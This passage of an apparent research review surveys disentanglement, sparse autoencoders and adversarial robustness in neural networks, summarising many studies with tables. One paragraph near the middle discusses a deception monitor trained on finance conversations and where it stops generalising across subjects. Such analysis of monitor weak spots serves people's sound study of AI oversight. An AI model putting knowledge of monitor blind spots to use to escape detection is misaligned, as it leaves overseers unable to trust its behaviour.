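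| Images left out of training | Disentanglement score | Error in training | Error on missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all factors | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| All images that combine certain values of some factors | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| All images beyond a certain value of one factor | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

The encoder causes part of the failure. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the codes of networks whose disentanglement scores were typically above 0.95. When they showed such a network a square on the right, a combination it had not seen in training, its encoder often placed the image among the codes of familiar combinations. A high score on the training data doesn't rule this out. A network trained on squares on the left and hearts on both sides can separate shape from position perfectly for those three combinations and still misplace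 a square on the right.

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested how well networks predict the factors in an image, rather than how well they generate images. They compared 17 approaches, including ordinary supervised networks, in more than 2,000 models. The networks trained on about 30 percent of the images in each of four datasets. The remaining images contained new combinations of factors, or factor values between or beyond those seen in training. Accuracy generally dropped sharply on these images, especially on photographs of objects attached to a robot arm. On 3D Shapes, however, the networks largely remained accurate on new combinations and in-between values.

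When only one factor had an unfamiliar value, the networks usually still predicted the others well, but they typically estimated the unfamiliar one too close to its training average. Networks trained without a disentanglement penalty also showed this partial independence, so it is not a benefit specific to disentangled codes.

Among the methods designed to disentangle, disentanglement scores had a correlation of 0.63 with performance on the new images. But these methods did worse overall than the supervised networks. Schott and colleagues also tested an ideal code that stayed disentangled on the new images, and a readout from it explained at least 99 percent of the variance in the factors. A disentangled code is therefore enough for reading factors from new images if the encoder can still produce one for them, but the trained encoders failed to do so.

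### Familiar encoders, unfamiliar tasks

The distinction between the encoder and the readout explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, tested the two separately. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs on a million simulated images of a robot finger and a cube. The images varied in seven factors, and half of the networks also learned from pairs of images that differed in only one factor. Only this half produced highly disentangled representations, with 29 percent of its networks scoring above 99 percent for disentanglement.

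In one test, the encoder was trained on cubes of eight colors, but the readout, which predicted factors other than color, was trained only on red cubes. Readouts from more disentangled codes made smaller errors on the other seven colors. If color has its own coordinate, a readout for position can leave that coordinate out, so a change of color doesn't affect its prediction. Disentanglement was strongly linked to smaller errors for decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, and mildly linked for neural networks, which can learn to unmix coordinates themselves.

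Disentanglement helped much less when the encoder had not been trained on the new colors, and it made little difference at best on 1,809 photographs of the real robot. Adding noise to the training images improved performance significantly in both cases, but had no effect when the encoder had been trained on the colors. Disentanglement thus seems to help a readout generalize within the range of data the encoder was trained on, while the encoder's own generalization depends on other things.

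Transfer to another dataset raises a related problem, because the new data may contain a factor that was absent from the encoder's training data. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) found that codes kept their disentangled properties when moved from one synthetic dataset to another, especially if the two shared factors. Color was harder to read from the code when it was a new factor. Fine-tuning helped much more when the classifier used the whole code than when it used a reduced version, which suggests that color was spread over several coordinates instead of having its own.

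### When the factors are correlated

The standard datasets contain every combination of factors equally often, but real factors are often correlated, as a person's height and foot length are. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that the usual VAE objective works against disentanglement when factors are correlated. A VAE generates data by sampling the coordinates of its code independently, so if height and foot length each have their own coordinate, it generates tall people with tiny feet more often than they occur in the data. It can match the data perfectly only if its coordinates mix the two factors.

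Suppose both factors are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Their sum and difference are then independent, so the model can match the data by giving one coordinate to overall size and another to the difference between height and foot length. If it separates height from foot length instead, its average log-likelihood is lower by

−½ ln(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation. That is 0.22 nats per image at a correlation of 0.6, and 1.16 at 0.95.

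Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, mostly on datasets in which they had correlated two factors. In one dataset, larger objects tended to appear at certain camera angles. They trained 180 models on the strongest version of this correlation, and even the most disentangled of these mixed size and angle. One coordinate followed the main line of the correlation and another ran across it, like the sum and difference above. The researchers could separate the factors after training with a few labels, or during training with pairs of images that shared some factors.

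Even when every factor is labeled, independence is not a sensible target if the factors are correlated. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that if one coordinate records height and another foot length, the coordinates are correlated because the factors are. A penalty that forces them to be independent can only succeed by making at least one of them less accurate. The paper instead proposes conditional independence, which means that among people of the same height, the height coordinate should not help predict the foot-length coordinate. A code that records both factors exactly meets this condition, and in the paper's experiments such codes stayed reliable when the correlation changed.

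Whether separating correlated factors is worth the lower likelihood depends on how the model will be used. The correlation is useful information on data like the training data. This is also why overlap between related features can help a narrow network. Träuble and colleagues want to remove the correlation for models that will be used on a different population, or whose decisions should not depend on a protected attribute such as sex.

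### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Later work has mostly narrowed the claim that disentanglement helps. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) concludes that the early support for this claim did not extend to harder tests. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship unclear and says the difficult case is factors that interact. A network can learn wall color and floor color separately because they affect different pixels, but shape and rotation affect the same pixels, so learning how a rotated heart looks doesn't tell the network how a rotated square will look.

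Two studies from 2026 are more favorable. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* trained networks on several tasks at once, using groups of neurons in which only the most active neuron stays on. Each group came to represent one factor. With 100 training examples, a classifier that used these representations scored 0.987 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) on pairs of categories missing from its training. Training on several tasks probably provides information about the factors that is missing from unlabeled images.

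*GDLAM* (2026) presents a model for robot training that divides its code for actions into four groups. The model's error rose less on unfamiliar data than that of the other models tested, including ones with a single undivided code. But it also had the lowest error on familiar data, so it may simply be a better model, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the code.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) concludes that a model can generalize to new combinations of concepts only if it represents different concepts linearly and along orthogonal directions. This is the strongest theoretical support here for orthogonality, but the condition is necessary rather than sufficient. A network could have orthogonal directions for shape and color on its training data and still misplace a new combination, as the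 encoders in *Lost in Latent Space* did. The result also covers only concepts that a model must be able to combine freely, so it doesn't require every feature to be orthogonal to every other.

### From a few factors to a language model

None of the image experiments tests a network with more factors than dimensions, because the codes usually have ten or more dimensions for five to seven main factors. The β-VAE loses accuracy because its penalty limits information, not because it has too few dimensions. In a language model, the gains from separation would also have to make up for the features that no longer fit when features must be orthogonal. In the image experiments, those gains were often small or temporary.

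Language features also fit the assumptions of a β-VAE poorly, because they are sparse and often correlated. Nobody has a complete list of them to label, and the impossibility result applies to any attempt to separate them all without labels. Methods such as concept whitening avoid this problem for a few chosen concepts by using labels.

A language model's training data are also far more varied. Montero and colleagues cite experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) on languages that neural networks develop to communicate with one another. Networks with either entangled or disentangled representations could handle new combinations if their training data were rich enough, although the more compositional languages were easier to learn. Varied data may therefore give a large language model much of the generalization that disentanglement was supposed to provide.

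The robot experiments suggest that separation could still help when inputs are new to a readout but familiar to the underlying model. Suppose researchers train a monitor to detect deception using labeled examples about finance, then apply it to conversations about medicine. The language model was trained on plenty of text about both subjects, so only the monitor is working outside its training data, like the readout trained on red cubes. If deception and subject matter have separate directions, the monitor is less likely to depend on the subject. Separate directions offer much less protection if the conversation is unlike anything in the model's own training data, because the model may not represent deception there in the same way.

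## What do sparse autoencoders show about the price of separated features?

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models far larger than the networks in the disentanglement experiments. An SAE rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few latents, and running the language model on the rewritten activations raises its loss. This increase measures how accurately the SAE describes a network that has already learned to use overlapping features. A network trained from the start to keep its features separate could do better or worse, so the increase doesn't measure how much separating features would raise the loss.

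A network trained to keep its features orthogonal could do better than a finished model running on an SAE's output, because its later layers would adapt to the separated features. But it could also do worse, since an SAE doesn't remove any overlap between features. A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 65,536 latents and writes its reconstruction back into the model's 2,304 dimensions, which can hold at most 2,304 orthogonal features. The SAE's error therefore doesn't include probably the largest drawback of orthogonality, having to drop features.

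### The loss from running on reconstructions

The best-known figure comes from *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024), in which OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When GPT-4 ran on the SAE's reconstructions of those activations, its loss rose to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

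*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reports the loss directly for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The model's loss was 2.453 nats per token without an SAE. The table shows how much it rose when the model ran on SAE reconstructions that used an average of 40 to 130 latents per token.

| Type of SAE | 40 latents | 70 latents | 100 latents | 130 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.312 | 0.203 | 0.156 | 0.140 |
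| BatchTopK | 0.109 | 0.078 | 0.062 | 0.049 |
| Matryoshka | 0.125 | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.049 |
| OrtSAE | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.049 |

The standard ReLU SAE penalizes the sum of the latents' values. BatchTopK instead keeps only the largest values in each batch, which directly sets the average number of active latents. With 70 latents, the ReLU SAE raised the loss 2.6 times as much as BatchTopK did for the same network. Because the increase depends this much on the choice of SAE, it cannot measure how much separating the network's features itself raises the loss.

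More recent SAEs still fail to capture a substantial part of the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested BatchTopK SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. With 160 active latents allowed per token, the SAEs explained between 81 and 89 percent of the variance in the activations.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

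Even an SAE with low reconstruction error may not find the features that the network uses. Suppose the activation for a comma is p + c, where p is the direction for "punctuation mark" and c is the direction for whatever distinguishes a comma from other punctuation. The two directions are orthogonal, and each has length 1. An SAE can reconstruct this activation exactly with two latents, each with a value of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. It can also do so with a single latent along (p + c)/√2, which lowers the penalty to 1.41.

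The penalty therefore favors separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, and the general punctuation latent can disappear. This is called feature splitting, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses punctuation as its example. Splitting also creates overlap. The new comma and period latents have a cosine of 0.5 with each other because both contain the punctuation direction p, even if p and the two distinguishing directions are all orthogonal in the network.

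In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops responding to some cases. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a four-layer transformer trained on children's stories. One latent in a 300-latent SAE responded to female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a new latent for that name also included the general female direction. As a result, one fewer latent is active whenever the name appears. Absorption would also make the general latent a poor monitor, since nobody could guess which words it misses. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

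Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents, and it comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied an SAE with one latent and two orthogonal features, a parent and a child that is active only when the parent is. In one of their cases, the parent is active alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with the child on another 10 percent. If each feature has a value of 1 when active and the latent points along the parent's direction, the SAE misses the child and has an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the latent 17° towards the child lowers the error to 0.07, so the latent that reconstructs the inputs best is a mixture of the two features.

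A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the mixing here, because the child never appears without the parent and the mixed latent is active no more often than a pure one. Hedging can also occur without a strict hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative component of the other. If they tend to occur together but can also occur alone, a strong enough penalty may prevent the mixing.

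Chanin and colleagues also saw hedging in Gemma-2-2B. They added one latent to a trained SAE with 8,192 latents and continued training. The new latent responded to links to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. Its direction had apparently included part of the missing feature. Hedging was much weaker in wider SAEs but still measurable at 65,536 latents. Making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging.

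### Orthogonal and nested dictionaries

OrtSAE adds a penalty on overlap within an SAE's dictionary, the set of directions of its latents. At each training step, it randomly divides the latents into groups of 8,192 and finds each latent's largest cosine with another member of its group. The penalty is the average of the squares of these cosines. Two latents can still point in opposite directions without raising the penalty, because only each latent's largest cosine counts.

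A Matryoshka SAE instead imposes an order on its latents. In the version for Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activations on their own, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions. If an early latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily", the smaller reconstructions would get worse, because they can't use a later latent for that name.

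Researchers often measure absorption using the first letters of words. They train a linear classifier on the model's activations to find the direction for "starts with E", for instance, and look for the latents that match it. They then count how often those latents stay inactive on words that start with E while a latent for the particular word supplies the direction. With 40 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK, but it explained 70 percent of the variance, compared with BatchTopK's 72 percent.

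Korznikov and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches at layer 20 of two models, with 70 active latents. In the table, overlap is the average cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbor.

| Model | Type of SAE | Variance explained | Overlap | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
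| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.070 |

OrtSAE cut the overlap by about two thirds and lost less than one percentage point of explained variance. At layer 12, with the same number of active latents, it raised the language model's loss by only 0.0007 nats more than BatchTopK did. Some of its latents look more basic. For example, a BatchTopK latent that responded only to the word "Queen" was close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for that word and one for royal titles in general.

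However, OrtSAE's dictionary overlapped less than the Matryoshka dictionary but still showed several times as much absorption. Reducing overlap helps, but it addresses absorption less directly than requiring the general latents to reconstruct the input on their own. The Matryoshka SAE also did better on a test of removing spurious correlations, in which researchers delete, for example, the gender latents from a classifier that should depend only on profession.

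Comparing OrtSAE's dictionary with random directions helps explain why its penalty does little harm. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the average cosine with the nearest neighbor is about 0.09, so OrtSAE's 0.112 is still slightly above chance. The penalty removed the extra overlap that BatchTopK had introduced, much of which probably came from splitting and absorption. It did not require fewer latents, as exact orthogonality would. The result is encouraging for people who want cleaner descriptions of existing models, but it does not measure what a model would lose if its own features were orthogonal. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) tests this more directly by using a similar penalty on an SAE and then fine-tuning a language model around it.

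Nesting has drawbacks too. Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE, because those levels are narrow SAEs. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the weights that activate the parent's latent, while absorption subtracts some, so the two errors can partly cancel. Weighting each inner level's training loss at about three quarters of the next larger level's improved several scores on Gemma-2-2B, but both problems remained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next.

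### Tests with known features

Nobody can check an SAE's latents against the true features of a real language model, so in *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once. Most features belong to hierarchies, and some are correlated. The average overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbor is about 0.15, roughly what the researchers would expect from a billion features in a model as wide as Gemma-2-2B. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the models have features.

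They scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best, using the F1 score, which penalizes missed detections and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Matryoshka SAEs did best, averaging about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so a linear readout could detect these features almost perfectly despite their overlap. Most of the SAEs' shortfall seems to come from having to find the features without labels and with too few latents, rather than from interference.

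Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used the benchmark to increase the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions while keeping the number of features fixed. Nearly every type of SAE then explained less of the variance. The exception was the matching pursuit SAE, a design from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) that selects latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. As overlap increased, its reconstructions improved, but its latents matched the true features less well. It could apparently use chance overlaps between directions to fit the activations.

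Stronger correlations between features had a smaller effect in the same direction. Most SAEs explained more of the variance but became slightly worse at detecting features, as expected from hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the benchmark's hierarchies, which are an extreme form of correlation, hid some of the effect. In both experiments, reconstruction error could fall while the description got worse, which is a serious problem for using that error to measure what is lost by separating features.

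A simpler test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) produced an even wider gap. They placed 3,200 independent, equally common features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A TopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents on every input instead of on average, recovered 99.9 percent from the same kind of data, so the overlap had not made the features impossible to find. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three types of SAE recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common features.

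The ranking of SAE types is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, where the Matryoshka SAE matched the true directions worst, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best. The two groups used different training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had changed the part of the Matryoshka loss that revives inactive latents, which improved their results.

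### Latents close to random directions

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) also asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a trained dictionary from a mostly random one. In one baseline, they fixed every latent's direction at random and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they let each direction move during training, but only within about 37° of its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

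| Test | Fully trained | Within 37° of random | Fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Detecting a concept with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Editing one attribute of a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The partly random latents were also nearly as easy to interpret. To test this, one language model described when a latent was active, and another used the description to predict its activity on new text. The predictions were 88 percent accurate for the latents that stayed within 37° and 90 percent accurate for the fully trained ones.

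Training still helps, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. Across all layers, models and baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 in the detection tests, so the gaps there are larger than they look.

The editing test may also be too weak to separate good SAEs from bad ones. It measures whether an edit can change one attribute, such as the country a model associates with Paris, without changing others, such as the language. The score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving other attributes alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. At the other two layers, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

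The 37° limit is also fairly loose, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature of the network. Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter cosine limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with a typical feature. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but detection with one latent still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68. A latent can therefore do well on these tests even if its direction is far from every feature in the network.

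The angles between SAE latents are an unreliable measure of a network's superposition because they depend on which SAE is used. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbor ranged from 0.11 for OrtSAE to 0.55 for a ReLU SAE, even though the network was the same. Studies that use SAEs to relate superposition to robustness have the same problem.

Counting latents is no more reliable, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs don't find a unique and complete list of features. When they doubled a dictionary's size, only about a third of the latents in the larger SAE represented new concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two SAEs can share many latents while each also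 has interpretable latents that the other lacks.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that SAEs of increasing size recovered a growing set of stable features in two large embedding models, which would be surprising if the latents were arbitrary. But a stable latent can still combine a general feature with a specific one, as the comma latent does. The angle between two such latents need not match any angle between the features the network uses.

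## Are networks with less overlap between features more robust?

Less overlap between features could make up for lower accuracy on ordinary inputs if it made a network more robust. A network is adversarially robust if it withstands small changes to its inputs chosen to cause mistakes. It is robust to noise if it withstands random errors in its inputs or in the labels it learns from. It is robust to distribution shift if it stays accurate on data unlike its training data, such as sketches when it was trained on photographs. A network can be robust in one of these ways but not in another.

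### How small changes add up

On ordinary inputs, interference stays small because few features are active and their contributions partly cancel. An attacker can make the contributions add up instead. If the attacker changes the value of each feature j by δⱼ, the reading of feature i changes by

Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ δⱼ, summed over all j.

The attacker therefore slightly raises every feature whose direction overlaps positively with wᵢ and slightly lowers every feature whose direction overlaps negatively. If the vector of changes has length at most η, the reading changes by at most η√(Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²). For unit-length directions, this limit is η if they are orthogonal and η√(d/m) if d of them are spread evenly over m dimensions.

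In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, 20 features are active with value 1, so the vector of feature values has length √20, or about 4.5. Suppose an attacker can change this vector by up to a tenth of its length, or about 0.45. If the directions were orthogonal, the attacker could raise the reading of an inactive feature to at most 0.45, below the detection threshold of 0.6. With overlap, the attacker can raise it to 1.41 by increasing the feature itself by 0.14 and changing each of the other 9,999 by about 0.004. Without an attacker, the typical interference was 0.13.

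Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on their toy autoencoder, with input changes of up to a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This may be because the largest possible squared change in a reading, as given by the formula, grows in proportion to d/m. More training data would not remove the weakness, because the network with the lowest average error on sparse data uses superposition.

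They were reluctant to blame superposition for adversarial attacks on real networks, because other theories explain such attacks without it. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), for example, argued that networks rely on patterns that predict labels in ordinary data but can be destroyed by tiny changes. An attacker on a real network also controls pixels or words rather than features, and has to find a change to the input that moves many features at once.

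### Attacks on a bottleneck classifier

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier simple enough that the best attack can be calculated exactly. Its input contains a group of numbers for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear layer compresses the input x into m dimensions, h = Wₑx, and a second linear layer gives class i the score ⟨wᵢ, h⟩. If there are more classes than dimensions, the class vectors wᵢ must overlap. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

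An attacker adds a change δ to the input to make the network choose class t instead of class s. This shifts the difference between the two scores by ⟨wₜ − wₛ, Wₑδ⟩. For a given length of δ, the shift is largest when δ points along Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ). In the trained networks, the inputs for class i had directions close to wᵢ, so the best attack changes those inputs in proportion to ⟨wᵢ, wₜ − wₛ⟩. The attack therefore also changes the inputs for unrelated classes if their vectors overlap with wₜ − wₛ.

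The pentagon shows how much this helps the attacker. Suppose its five directions represent five classes with one input number each, and the input is 1 for class 1 and 0 for the rest. A change of length 0.37 can make the network score class 2 as high as class 1. The inputs are then 0.86 for class 1, 0.14 for class 2, 0.22 for class 3, 0 for class 4 and −0.22 for class 5, so class 1 is still clearly correct. If the five vectors were orthogonal, the attacker would need a change of length 0.71, which would make the inputs for classes 1 and 2 equal at 0.5. Any further change in the same direction would make class 2 the correct answer.

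Stevinson and colleagues compared the calculated attacks with attacks found by following the gradient. The average cosine between them was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. This is expected because the gradient of the difference between two scores in a linear network is the calculated direction. In the largest network, two attacks that don't use gradients also partly matched the calculated attacks, with cosines of 0.79 and 0.55.

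The mechanism also helps explain why an attack developed on one network often works on another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with 7 classes in 2 dimensions from different random starting points. When the inputs were independent, the arrangement of the classes varied between networks, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When inputs from pairs of classes were active together, 33 percent transferred. In a third dataset, the classes had a circular order and neighbors tended to be active together. Nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement, up to a rotation, and 98 percent of attacks transferred. A rotation preserves every inner product, so it leaves the best attack unchanged.

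One experiment varied the number of classes per dimension to test whether less overlap makes a network more robust. The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Having more classes to distinguish can't be the whole explanation, because the network was right 87 percent of the time with 10 classes in 5 dimensions but only 11 percent of the time with 8 classes in 2 dimensions.

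When there were as many dimensions as classes, the class vectors became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. But Shi and colleagues point out that this test changes the number of dimensions per class. It doesn't make the features orthogonal in a network that has more features than dimensions. To keep its class vectors orthogonal in two dimensions, a five-class network would have to ignore three classes, and it would then misclassify most of their inputs even without an attack.

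Stevinson and colleagues imposed orthogonality at a fixed width for a single class by keeping its vector orthogonal to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the other classes have one fewer dimension to share, so protecting one class may make the others more vulnerable.

### Image classifiers

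Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a layer of adjustable width just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they predicted the effect on every class from the overlaps between class vectors, then compared this with how much the altered pixels pushed each class's score, leaving out the original class and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

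Overlap therefore influences attacks on these networks, but reducing it did little to stop them. The next table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range, and the corruptions include blur, noise and weather effects.

| Dimensions in the layer | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 50.2 |
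| 3 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 77.2 |

Stevinson and colleagues argue that low capacity alone can't explain the vulnerability, because accuracy under attack stays low even when accuracy on unaltered and corrupted images rises. But overlap between class vectors doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average size of the cosine between these vectors from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack rose by only about two points. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, or the attacks may exploit a different weakness. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary.

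Less overlap didn't make the networks more robust to corrupted images either. They kept 85 to 87 percent of their ordinary accuracy on these images at every width, so less overlap helped only by raising ordinary accuracy.

### Does adversarial training reduce overlap?

Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained toy autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied superposition by changing how sparse the features were. Vulnerability correlated with the number of features per dimension at about 0.99. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, though they argue that this should make the trend look weaker than it is. Networks that arranged their features in opposite pairs were less vulnerable than the trend predicts, so the arrangement of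 overlapping features seems to matter as well as their number.

They then used adversarial training, in which a network learns from a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This training made the toy networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had also found that adversarial training reduces superposition, but they could eliminate it only with attacks as large as 80 percent of the input's length.

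Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, traces the effect to dropped features. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features had values up to 6 and the other 70 had values up to 0.2. At each of four sparsity levels, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training dropped none of them at the two highest levels.

The design of the experiment makes this outcome likely. The attacker could change the input by about 1, which is a tenth of the input's average length and five times the largest value of a weak feature. No network could read a weak feature reliably under that attack. Adversarial training removed the features that were easiest to attack, but the remaining 30 still had to share 20 dimensions, so they could not all be orthogonal.

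Researchers can't directly measure or control superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on several versions of ResNet18 that had received different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But the activations of robust networks might occupy fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if their features overlapped more.

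They also found that attacks activate more latents. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 latents on average, and an image altered by a strong attack activated 351. Attacks would have this effect if they worked by slightly activating many features, but an SAE may also activate more latents for any image unlike those it was trained on.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion with another measure based on SAEs. They calculated each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

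F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If four latents share the activation equally, F is 4. If one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, F is about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

Adversarial training raised the effective number of features in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the task and the size of the network. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, the number should always have fallen. It rose to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60 percent on tasks with ten. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but the count in the later layers rose to as much as four times its original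 value.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features that make it more robust, while one without it has to drop features. This fits the toy experiments, where 100 features competed for 20 dimensions. The ResNet-18 results are harder to reconcile with those of Gorton and Lewis, though the two groups used different datasets and measures.

Neither measure is reliable enough to settle the disagreement. The effective number of features rises whenever a network spreads its activation more evenly over the latents, regardless of the angles between the latents' directions. Both measures also depend on how well the SAE has found the network's features. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure only for comparisons and do not claim to have shown whether changes in superposition cause changes in robustness.

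### Noisy labels, few examples and unfamiliar images

The evidence on robustness to noise is more favorable, though it is more about neurons with clearer meanings than about features with less overlap. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of a ResNet-18 trained without labels. They compared these outputs with two more monosemantic alternatives. One was the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The other was the outputs of a similarly trained network that could not produce negative values, which makes most of its outputs zero on any one image. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

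| Test | Ordinary outputs | SAE latents | Non-negative outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 30% of training labels wrong | 60.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| 60% of training labels wrong | 54.9 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
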